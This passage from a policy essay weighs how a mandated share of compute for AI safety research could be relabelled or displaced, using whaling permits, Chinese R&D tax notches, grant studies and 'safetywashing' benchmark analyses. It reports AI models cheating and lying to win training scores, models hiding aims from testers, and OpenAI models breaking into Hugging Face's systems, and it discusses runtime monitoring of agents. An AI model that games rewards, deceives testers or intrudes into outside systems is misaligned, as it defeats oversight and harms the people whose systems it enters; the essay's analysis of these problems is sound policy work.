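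Japan said it would comply with the court's order, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). The order covered only JARPA II, so Japan could still design another research programme. Japan returned to the Antarctic in late 2015 with a new plan to kill 333 minkes a year and no fin or humpback whales. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

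A research permit exempted whalers from a ban. As with the fish quota, the closest AI parallel is therefore a cap on capability research that exempts safety work. A court might be too slow to enforce such a cap. The whaling case took almost four years, and a company that tripled its compute every year would have increased it more than sixtyfold in that time.

### Chinese firms at a tax threshold

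A tax cut in China resembles a safety floor more closely, because firms had to report spending a minimum share of their sales on research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the programme, called InnoCom, in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. From 2008, firms that qualified as high-tech paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of the standard 25 percent. The minimum share depended on the firm's size. Firms also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

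Firms that reported enough research spending paid less tax on all their profit. For example, a hypothetical firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and 8 million of research spending would need a research budget of 9 million, or 3 percent of sales, to qualify. If it relabelled 1 million of managers' salaries and travel as research, its total costs would stay the same and its tax bill would fall by 3 million.

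The economists had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold, whereas the number of firms should change smoothly as research spending rises if the threshold had no influence. Small firms clustered at 6 percent of sales, medium firms at 4 percent and large firms at 3 percent, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, showed no clear clustering until they lost those rates, and then they clustered at 3 percent too.

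Bunching shows that the tax cut changed what firms reported, but they might have done more research rather than relabelled other costs. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside office equipment, business travel and the salaries of administrative staff. In all three groups, spending on these other items dropped at the threshold for the tax cut. This is evidence of relabelling, because a firm that was really expanding its research would have no obvious reason to spend less on them at exactly that point.

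| Firm's yearly sales | Research threshold, share of sales | Rise in reported research among firms near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

For large firms, the drop in administrative costs equals about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The economists found no such drop in other costs and no sign that firms had understated their sales to raise research spending as a percentage of sales. Firms would have struggled to invent expenses, because the tax authority held invoices from their suppliers. Relabelling a real expense as research was easier, and an auditor looking at one firm might miss it.

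Relabelling may not explain all of the drop. The tax cut may also have led firms to record research they had overlooked, or to move resources out of administration. Chen and colleagues reran their analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their other main estimates barely changed.

#### How much of the research was real

To separate real research from relabelling, the economists built a model of a firm that can do either. Research makes the firm more productive later but costs money now. Relabelling saves that money but carries a risk of punishment, which rises steeply with the share relabelled. They fitted the model to large firms, which account for more than 80 percent of research spending.

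In the fitted model, relabelling made up an average of 24.2 percent of the research that participating firms reported. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4 percent at the median firm, though by much less than the reported figures suggest.

A firm that reports exactly 3 percent of sales as research, and matches both of those typical figures, does real research worth about 2.3 percent of sales. Without the tax cut, it would have done just under 2 percent. Its reported research has risen by about half but its real research by only a sixth, and only about a tenth of the reported total is research it would not otherwise have done.

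Firms relabelled more when real research was harder for them, for instance because they had few promising projects. A larger reward also increased relabelling. In a simulation with a 6 percent threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points, though it also increased real research. A safety floor could similarly encourage relabelling if it rose faster than companies could find useful projects. The AI Futures Project proposes a gradual increase, which would reduce the pressure to relabel.

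The economists also compared InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit for added research, open to every firm. If nobody relabelled, the credit would be a far cheaper way to increase research. If firms relabelled 24 percent under both schemes, the credit would cost more. The two would cost the same if firms relabelled about 14 percent under the credit. InnoCom's advantage is that tax officials can concentrate their checks on the firms that apply. This would be easier still with AI, because there are few leading companies. However, compute is probably easier to relabel than office expenses, because it leaves no supplier's invoice for each project.

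### Random checks in Britain

Britain also gives companies tax relief for research. Its tax authority, HMRC, first estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6 percent of the relief in 2020–21. After changing its method, it raised the estimate to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion, International Accounting Bulletin reported. Much of the increase came from checking a random sample of claims. The estimate for the smaller firms' scheme rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error in R&D tax* (2023).

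These figures include honest mistakes as well as deliberate relabelling, so they aren't directly comparable with the Chinese estimate. But they show how far an official figure can be from the result of a random check. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) reported that the rate later fell to 9.9 percent for 2022–23, after HMRC tightened the rules and checked more claims. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits government departments, still qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of material fraud and error in these reliefs.

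### Signs to look for in an AI company

Anyone who follows an AI company closely could see some of the signs that exposed relabelling in whaling and tax. Detecting others would require a detailed breakdown of the company's compute or access to its records.

| Sign in the older cases | What to look for in an AI company | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dead whales, but two papers based on nine of them | Large safety budgets with few results that used much of the compute | Published research and the compute behind it |
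| An official who called the programme necessary for the meat supply | A project described to regulators as safety and to investors as product development | Public statements and company filings |
| Firms clustered at the tax threshold | A safety share that stays barely above the minimum | The published share over several periods |
| A drop in other administrative costs at the threshold | A drop in neighbouring categories when safety's share rises | A full breakdown from before and after the rule |
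| Catch targets that Japan kept after years of shortfalls | Safety plans that stay the same although teams receive far less compute | Plans and delivery records |
| Sample sizes without reasons | Experiments far larger than their question requires | Project proposals |

The best evidence of relabelling in China was a drop in office expenses, which InnoCom was not meant to reduce. A similar drop in compute for capability research would be harder to interpret under a safety floor. Many supporters want the floor to take compute from that research, so honest compliance would also cause a drop.

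Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research and a new rule requires 15 percent. It could report any of these splits afterwards:

| Reported percent of all compute | Before the rule | Real shift to safety | Testing and classifiers relabelled | Capability research relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Routine product testing | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
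| Misuse classifiers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Capability research | 45 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Customers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An outsider with the full breakdown could spot the relabelled testing and classifiers, because a company that still sells its models has no reason to stop either activity. Relabelled capability research is harder to spot because it produces the same figures as a real shift away from it. Watching how fast the company's models improve wouldn't help much, since in Gan's main case a real cut in capability research from 45 to 35 percent slows progress by only about 12 percent, which outsiders could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Somebody would have to look at the individual projects, and even then, work that serves both safety and capability would be hard to classify.

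A safety share just above the minimum is weak evidence of mislabelling for a similar reason. It suggests the company would have spent or reported less without the rule, but an honest company that dislikes the rule would also stop at the minimum.

Published results are easier to check, and the AI Futures Project would count only safety research that companies publish. But counting papers would reward padding, as when six voyage reports lengthened Japan's list of whaling research papers. A better measure is the share of the reserved compute that went into the published results. In JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic whaling research programme, the two peer-reviewed papers used data from a quarter of one percent of the minke whales killed. An AI company's share can be low for good reasons, since experiments fail and some findings would help attackers if published. Outsiders who find a low share should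 ask the company about it before accusing it of relabelling.

The Court considered the signs together. Japan had an explanation for almost every one, and some of its explanations were partly true, but together they did not justify the scale of the killing. The economists found the pattern in China using tax returns from thousands of firms on both sides of the threshold. Too few leading AI companies exist for that kind of comparison, so an outsider would depend more on each company's own history. That requires a detailed breakdown from before any floor takes effect, but Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers only a single week.

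## Research that serves safety and capability at once

Even an honest company would struggle to say how much of its compute goes to safety. Much of the research that makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so the same chip-hour can count as both safety and capability work. Outsiders who count papers have a similar problem. In 2024 Semafor reported a Georgetown University count that put safety at 2 percent of AI research. The researchers included a paper if experts would consider it highly relevant to safety, which left a lot to judgement. Companies could also argue that they build safety into their ordinary engineering, which would be missed in a count of separate papers or projects.

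### Human feedback, from safety project to chatbot

Training from human feedback began as safety research and became a standard step in making a chatbot. Nobody can write a formula for a polite and honest answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a model, now called a reward model, to predict such choices. Developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model.

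Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training AI models on human feedback, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Rob Wiblin, the host of Christiano's lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), calls the method "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible" in his introduction. A language model without such training mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

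The same training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and admit what it doesn't know, and OpenAI still treats it as safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists better reward models among the "core alignment techniques" that the company was extending to more of its training. Christiano, now worried about training for high scores, argues that it produces models that cheat and lie to get those scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes just teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

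Whether compute spent on training models with human feedback counted as safety research depends partly on the year. In 2017 OpenAI had no chatbot to sell, but by the end of 2022 its best-known product, ChatGPT, depended on the method, and the company would have paid for it even without a safety budget.

### Interpretability, evaluations and monitoring

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. They hope to improve safety by catching models that hide their aims from testers who see only the models' answers. Engineers can use the same methods to trace an error that annoys customers, or to find parts of a model that do little and could be cut to make it cheaper to run. It is hard to say how large these product benefits are. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure the overlap between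 safety and capability, left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

A company can use evaluations to find out that a model is too dangerous to release, for instance because it knows how to make a biological weapon. Developers can also use them as targets. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) separates "diagnostic" tests, which check whether a model has crossed a threshold, from "hill-climbing" tests, whose scores researchers try to raise. But a test's role can change. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and it has since become a common measure of capability.

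Monitoring means watching what models do while they run and stopping harmful actions. It protects outsiders from an AI agent that breaks into their systems. It also protects paying customers from an agent that deletes the wrong files, and makes the company more willing to let its agents work unattended. Most of the cost comes from running the monitors rather than inventing them, which raises the separate question of whether that spending counts as research.

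### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, asked which safety tests a company could pass just by building a more capable model. They called it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

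> capability score = w₁ × result on test 1 + w₂ × result on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × result on test 12

They put all the results on a common scale and chose the weights w so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible. This score, which statisticians call the first principal component, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

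| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Supervising models on hard science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
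| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first five safety tests in the table effectively measured capability. Overall, about half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. MT-Bench is the most relevant to the history of training on human feedback, because it measures roughly what that training aims to improve.

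More capable models do worse on WMDP because they know more about everything, including pathogens, so scores have an almost perfect negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues consider such a test hard to abuse because a company can't advertise a bigger model as progress on it.

How closely a safety measure tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the answers to which it assigns 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, because it also rewards being right. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

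Ren and colleagues proposed that anyone who publishes a safety test should report its correlation with capability, and that researchers should design tests where the correlation is low. They also said companies should claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved relative to capability. They named three sources of safetywashing: companies' public relations, researchers' wish to please funders, and the reputation of well-known safety teams, whose work people assume is about safety.

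In their post, adamk and colleagues apply the argument to budgets. If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, ordinary development will solve it. So safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse, particularly if they have little compute during a period of very fast AI progress. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but a problem that stronger models will eventually solve can still do damage before then.

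### Objections and newer measurements

A reader named shash42 objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than they describe the tests. Capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. If companies started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point.

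The method is also limited for accounting because it compares finished models, whereas an auditor has to classify projects. A team might make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness and capability rise together across models. Ren and colleagues similarly accept that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare methods on a single model. The ideal, according to adamk and colleagues, is a training method that makes safety improve along with capability. If a team found one, the correlation would rise, and a rule that excluded highly correlated work would exclude that team's research.

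Later measurements give a mixed picture:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cyberattacks. Safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on a popular chatbot leaderboard.
- *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where models did better on a general knowledge exam (−0.47), but this link almost vanished (−0.03) after the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages.
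- Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability tests more closely than they tracked one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones, measured something more distinct.

The *XL-SafetyBench* result fits shash42's objection, because the original link came from comparisons that can't separate capability from other differences between models, including their safety training. It doesn't prove the objection, since removing those averages also removes any real effect of a model's overall capability.

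Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, but a company that used safety compute to raise it might mostly be improving the model's reasoning.

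How closely a safety test tracks general capability still depends on the choice of scoring formula and models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and says which were unsafe. The test's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with the general knowledge exam. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16 across 20 models, though it had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested nine. The official score is also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

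In the same study, one of the least capable models, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best score on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The test counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model's low capability may have improved its score. An AI company that made its agents more competent could therefore lower their safety score even if they were no more willing to do harm.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and also found serious shortcomings. Such correlations give an auditor reason to doubt a company that offers a higher TruthfulQA score as proof of safety research, but they are too sensitive to the formula and the sample to determine how many chip-hours should count.

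### Research and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI expanded its monitoring of training and testing after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026, it estimated the extra compute for this monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work.

That figure is a percentage of the monitored work only, not of all OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute that work used, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* said that AI companies were already devoting 20 percent of their resources to alignment problems, although the article itself explained that OpenAI had not said this.

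At OpenAI's rate of 20 percent overhead, a company with 100 units of compute that monitors 30 units of work uses another 6 units, or 6 percent of the total, for monitoring. Monitoring can never exceed a sixth of all compute at this rate, because even if the company used every chip for monitored work or monitoring, the split would be about 83.3 to 16.7. But the company could meet a 5 percent safety floor by monitoring just 25 units of work, without doing any research.

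There is a reasonable case for counting this monitoring cost toward the safety share. Monitoring can prevent harm today, whereas a research project may produce nothing. If a company gets credit only for research, it has a reason to run cheaper monitors and move the chips to experiments that count. Monitoring also overlaps with research, because monitors uncover misbehaviour that researchers then study. OpenAI told The Register that the expense reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it, so careful monitoring puts a company at a cost disadvantage to less careful rivals.

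The argument against counting monitoring as safety compute is that it grows with the work being monitored. If a company doubles its capability experiments, it doubles the monitoring too, and with it the safety compute it can report. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. The monitors are therefore part of doing that research, much as guards are part of running a bank. In Gan's terms, they lower the danger of running today's model but add little to the knowledge that protects against later ones.

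The case against counting the running of monitors is stronger when the share is meant to pay for research. The "internal research" the OpenAI spokesperson mentioned is what the company monitors, and monitoring research is different from doing it. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external uses, so the cost of monitoring now also depends on how much customers use them. The same document mentions work that is clearly research, such as finding out what makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor. A company could count the compute for that work and for building and testing new monitors, and report the daily running cost separately. A regulator could require monitoring directly so that companies don't cut back on it to save money.

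### Three ways to count the same projects

Even when running costs are excluded, the safety share depends on how a rule treats research that serves both safety and capability. A strict rule counts a safety project only if it brings no capability benefit. A purpose rule counts everything done for safety, whatever else it achieves. A mixed rule gives full credit to pure safety work and half credit to work that serves both.

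The table applies them to a hypothetical company with 100 units of research compute. The company did the first four projects for safety and the last two for its product.

| Project | Units | Strict rule | Purpose rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden goals, no use to the product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability work that also helps engineers fix errors | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
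| Human feedback to make the model more honest, which customers also like | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A hard science test for supervision experiments, also used to improve the model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Human feedback to make the model more helpful, which also makes it obey limits better | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Training a larger model | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Safety share** | **100** | **2%** | **12%** | **9%** |

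A floor of 5 percent of research compute would require this company to more than double its safety work under the strict rule, but would require no increase under the other two.

The main attraction of the strict rule is that it favors research the product team has no reason to fund, since a reserve exists to pay for work the market neglects. But research would stop counting once it proved useful to the product team. If the tests for hidden goals also helped engineers find ordinary faults, the company's safety share would fall from 2 percent to zero. Researchers would then have a reason to avoid useful methods, or at least not to look for their uses. An auditor would also have to judge research as of a set date, because human feedback might have passed in 2017 and would have failed by 2022. Gan finds that modest capability spillover can justify more safety research, which is another reason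 not to exclude everything with a side benefit.

Under the purpose rule, researchers can choose the most promising method without worrying about who else might use it. But the company could raise its safety share from 12 to 16 percent without changing any work, by rewriting the proposal for its helpfulness project to stress obedience to limits. An auditor could ask, as the court did about Japan's whaling, whether the safety aim justifies the size of the project. That test might work for a 4-unit experiment, but it would be harder to apply to chatbots, because training them to please customers and training them to behave well often use the same data in the same run.

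The mixed rule makes the stated motive less important, but its half credit is as arbitrary as any other fraction. Safety might account for nine tenths of one project's value and a tenth of another's. The rule also rewards bundling. If the company added some safety training to its 84-unit run and declared that the run served both purposes, it could claim 42 more units, and its share would rise from 9 to 51 percent. To prevent this, a regulator would have to make companies split large runs into their parts, which would require the same judgement that the half credit was supposed to avoid.

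None of the three rules accounts for which projects the company would have funded anyway. It would almost certainly have paid for the helpfulness training, and probably most of the honesty training, because customers don't like being misled. Without a reserve, the company would be most likely to cut the tests for hidden goals. These tests make up all of the strict count but only a sixth of the purpose count, so the company could cut all of them and still report 10 percent under the purpose rule.

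## Reserved money that replaces other money

A company can use every reserved chip-hour for genuine safety research and still do no more of it than before, if it cuts its other safety spending to match. Economists have studied this kind of displacement since the late 1960s, mostly in grants from one level of government to another. In theory displacement should be almost complete, but many of their measurements show that it isn't.

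### When a floor binds

Any organisation with a fixed budget faces the same constraint:

> spending on the purpose + spending on everything else = total budget

A floor doesn't change the total. It only rules out the splits that give the purpose less than the minimum, so its effect depends on the share the organisation would otherwise have chosen:

> points added = floor − share without the floor (or zero, if the floor is lower)

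If an organization would spend 6 percent of its budget on safety anyway, a 5 percent floor adds nothing, while a 25 percent floor adds 19 percentage points. The share it would spend without a floor may differ from last year's share. If it was going to raise safety spending to 15 percent anyway, the 25 percent floor adds only 10 points.

To receive federal money for most highway projects, a US state has to pay at least 20 percent of the cost, but this minimum rarely affects how much states spend. In 2000, states paid about 49 percent of capital spending on the roads that qualified, according to *Federal-Aid Highways* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. When federal grants rose, most states could therefore cut their own highway spending and still collect all the new money.

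Grants differ from a compute floor in one important way, because they make the total budget larger. Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, sets out the standard theory for a state that already spends more on highways than it receives in grants:

> highway spending = β × (federal grants + residents' income) + a constant

Here β is the share of each extra dollar that residents want to spend on highways. Suppose β is 0.05 and a state spending $100 million of its own money on highways receives a $20 million highway grant. The state raises highway spending to $101 million, cuts its own contribution to $81 million and lowers taxes by $19 million. The grant has the same effect as a $20 million rise in residents' income. Displacement stops only when the state has withdrawn all its own money. If the state had been spending $10 million, it would have to spend the whole $20 million grant on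 highways, so highway spending would rise by $10 million.

### How a floor can become a ceiling

A legal minimum could even reduce safety spending. Before the rule, a manager who wanted to cut safety from 6 to 5 percent had to defend the cut. Afterwards, the manager can reply that the company meets the legal standard, and can tell a safety team that asks for 8 percent the same thing.

A company may also worry that regulators will raise the floor if it shows it can reserve more. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the floor rises only if safety research makes progress, so a company that didn't want to give up more compute would have a reason to make its safety research look unproductive.

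A reserved share could also weaken outside pressure to fund safety research. In *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker suggest that a well-publicised education lottery might persuade poorly informed voters that schools already have enough money, which would let legislators move funds elsewhere. They also consider whether the earmark might instead increase school spending by making it more rewarding for legislators. Either could happen with AI safety. A legislature could limit the risk of reserved money replacing other money by requiring each company to spend the floor or its own earlier share, whichever is higher.

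### Money that sticks where it hits

Economists began testing the theory of grants in the late 1960s. They found that an extra dollar of residents' income raised local government spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raised it by 30 cents to a dollar. Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect, because money seems to stick where it hits. In *The Flypaper Effect*, Inman (2008) counted more than 3,500 papers on it.

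Some of the early results were probably too high. Researchers sometimes mistook matching grants, which pay more when the recipient spends more, for plain transfers. Governments that cared a lot about a service might also have lobbied harder for grants to support it. More recent studies avoid much of this problem by looking at money that arrived for reasons unrelated to what the recipient wanted. Inman describes four of them:

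- Gordon studied changes in federal aid for schools with poor pupils, known as Title I, that followed new census counts. School spending rose dollar for dollar in the first year. Within three years, most of the money had gone back to residents as lower local taxes.
- Ladd studied a tax windfall that states received after the federal tax reform of 1986. They spent 40 cents of each dollar, against 3 cents from a dollar of residents' income.
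- Singhal found that states put 20 cents of each dollar from a legal settlement with tobacco companies into tobacco control. Extra income added almost nothing to those programmes.
- Dahlberg and colleagues compared Swedish municipalities just above and just below a threshold for extra national aid. The aid raised spending dollar for dollar, with no cut in local taxes.

*The flypaper sticks even when aid travels overseas* (2021) estimates that a dollar of foreign aid raises public spending in the recipient country by 21 to 42 cents, while a dollar of domestic income raises it by 9 to 16 cents.

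Inman thinks politics is the most promising explanation, since voters can't fully control what officials do with money. In a simple version from Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld's *The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants*, officials find it easier to leave taxes unchanged when a grant arrives than to raise them when residents become richer.

An AI company probably has less of this friction, because its executives can move compute between teams far more easily than voters can get money back from a state government. A compute floor also adds no new chips, so the grant studies would apply more directly if a foundation or government donated compute to a company's safety team. The team might keep some of the increase because it would have its own staff and plans, but the company could also reduce the compute it provides to the team the following quarter.

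### Lotteries that pay for schools

State lotteries are a good test of whether earmarking money for a purpose raises total spending on it, because some states reserve the profits for schools while others put them in the general fund. School budgets are usually much larger than lottery profits, so a legislature can easily offset the earmark by cutting other school funding. Novarro (2002) points out in *Does Earmarking Matter?* that ordinary economic reasoning therefore predicts the earmark will have no effect on total school spending.

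Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed states with lotteries over time. Of the 38 states that had lotteries at the time of the study, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary education. About 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts. In states that paid the profits into the general fund, schools gained about 30 cents per dollar. The earmark itself therefore added roughly 20 to 40 cents per dollar. Novarro's estimate, that schools gain 36 cents more from an earmarked dollar than from one without an earmark, is within that range.

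Both comparisons are weaker because states choose whether to earmark. If voters in one state start to care more about schools, legislators may earmark the lottery and also raise school spending for other reasons. Following the same states over time helps control for lasting differences between them, but not for a change in voters' priorities that coincides with the earmark. The estimate of 20 to 40 cents could therefore be too high. Other researchers have found little or no gain for schools.

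Reserved money can also displace some kinds of spending within the purpose it is meant to support. In *Supplement or Supplant?* (2020), Bell, Wehde and Stucky studied lottery earmarks for higher education from 1990 to 2009, comparing changes in states that adopted an earmark with changes in states that didn't. State funding for higher education rose slightly and merit-based financial aid rose a lot, but need-based aid fell. Total spending on higher education would not have shown this loss to poorer students, just as total spending on safety research could hide a shift from hard problems to convenient ones.

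### Federal money for highways

Highway grants and highway spending rise together, but this is weak evidence that grants increase spending, because a state's desire for a project can raise both. In Knight's example, Boston's Big Dig, Massachusetts wanted to put an elevated highway underground, so it lobbied for federal money and also spent heavily itself.

To isolate the effect of the grants, Knight used each state's political power in Congress, which should affect its grants but not how much its residents wanted new roads. Knight measured that power by the state's seats on the transport committees, its members in the majority party and their years of service. Using data for 47 states from 1983 to 1997, Knight estimated that a dollar of grants raised total highway spending by only 12 cents, because states withdrew 88 cents of their own money. The result, published as *Endogenous Federal Grants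 and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (2002), became influential because it seemed to vindicate the theory.

The main weakness is that political power predicted grants poorly. The F-statistic, a standard measure of predictive strength, was 2.64, and economists usually want at least 10. The 12-cent estimate therefore has a wide margin of error, from about minus 70 to plus 94 cents. Knight pointed out that weak predictors should bias the estimate towards a flypaper effect, which makes the low figure more striking. But *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States* (Leduc and Wilson, 2022) repeated the study, changing it step by step, and found that the estimate also depended heavily on other choices.

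| Version of the analysis | Years | Extra highway spending per grant dollar | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's original method and data | 1983–1997 | $0.12 | ± $0.82 |
| Other grant data and local prices | 1983–1997 | $0.30 | ± $0.53 |
| Also allowing for national conditions in each year | 1983–1997 | $0.54 | ± $0.55 |
| Also adding later years | 1983–2018 | $1.61 | ± $0.54 |
| Funding formulas in place of political power | 1983–2019 | $1.16 | ± $0.20 |

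Allowing for national conditions matters because a recession or a change in federal policy can affect grants and state spending at the same time. The last version is the most precise. Congress distributes most highway money by formulas that use figures such as interstate miles and traffic, usually from three years earlier, and these figures predict grants very well. A possible weakness is that a state where driving keeps increasing may receive more under the formula and also want to spend more of its own money. Leduc and Wilson think this problem is small because the figures are old and the formulas rarely change.

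Using its own statistical model, GAO got a result in between, estimating that states used about half of the increase in federal grants from 1983 to 2000 to replace their own highway money. The estimated rate rose from 18 cents per dollar in the mid-1980s to just under 60 cents in the 1990s, but the first figure isn't statistically distinguishable from zero and the second could be anywhere from 21 to 97 cents.

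### Why the estimates differ

Studies disagree partly because they count different spending. GAO cites a study by Meyers of the years 1976 to 1982, which found that for each dollar of federal grants, states moved 63 cents of their own money from roads that qualified for federal aid to other roads. Meyers therefore found no loss to highways as a whole. Similarly, if a company moves its own compute from one safety project to another, that counts as displacement only if the reserved compute was meant to add to the first project rather than to safety research as a whole. Knight counted spending by states but not by local governments, which might have made up some of what the states withdrew.

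Estimates of displacement also depend on when it is measured. Gordon found none after one year and a great deal after three. Leduc and Wilson found the opposite pattern in one version of their analysis, where a dollar of grants raised spending by 63 cents in the first year but by about a dollar over six years, probably because roads take a long time to plan and build. A check on a compute floor after a single quarter could therefore underestimate or overestimate displacement.

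How much money is replaced also depends on the type of grant and the recipient. GAO reports that open-ended matching grants, under which the federal government keeps paying a share of whatever the state spends, typically add 38 cents of state money per federal dollar. A capped grant stops encouraging extra state spending once the state reaches the cap. Leduc and Wilson found that states with above-average savings passed on about 15 cents more of each dollar over six years, perhaps because they needed the money less elsewhere. Leading AI companies look more like the states with low savings, since customers want more compute than the companies can supply.

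Together, the studies are evidence against the prediction that reserved money almost completely replaces other money, but they don't support a single estimate of how much a new earmark would replace.

### Rules against displacement

Legislators have tried two main rules to stop recipients from withdrawing their own money. A maintenance-of-effort rule requires the recipient to keep spending as much as it did in some earlier period. A supplement-not-supplant rule bars the recipient from using the grant for anything it would otherwise have paid for with its own money.

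GAO's *Proposed Changes In Federal Matching And Maintenance Of Effort Requirements* reports that 39 of the 52 largest federal grant programmes had some form of maintenance rule in 1980. GAO concluded that most were too weak to prevent displacement, often because nobody updated the required amount for inflation. Many agencies didn't enforce the rule against supplanting because they couldn't reliably establish what a state had intended to spend. GAO recommended abolishing that rule and strengthening the maintenance rules.

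Under TANF, the main US cash welfare programme, states must spend at least 75 percent of what they spent before a 1996 reform. CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty group, notes that this amount doesn't rise with prices or population, and that inflation alone has halved its value. So in real terms, a state now has to spend less than 40 percent of what it spent before the reform. States can also count spending by outside groups toward the requirement. GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* reports that 16 states did so in 2015, and one of them counted the value of food that a food bank gave to poor families. An AI company under a similar rule might count safety research that universities did with its models.

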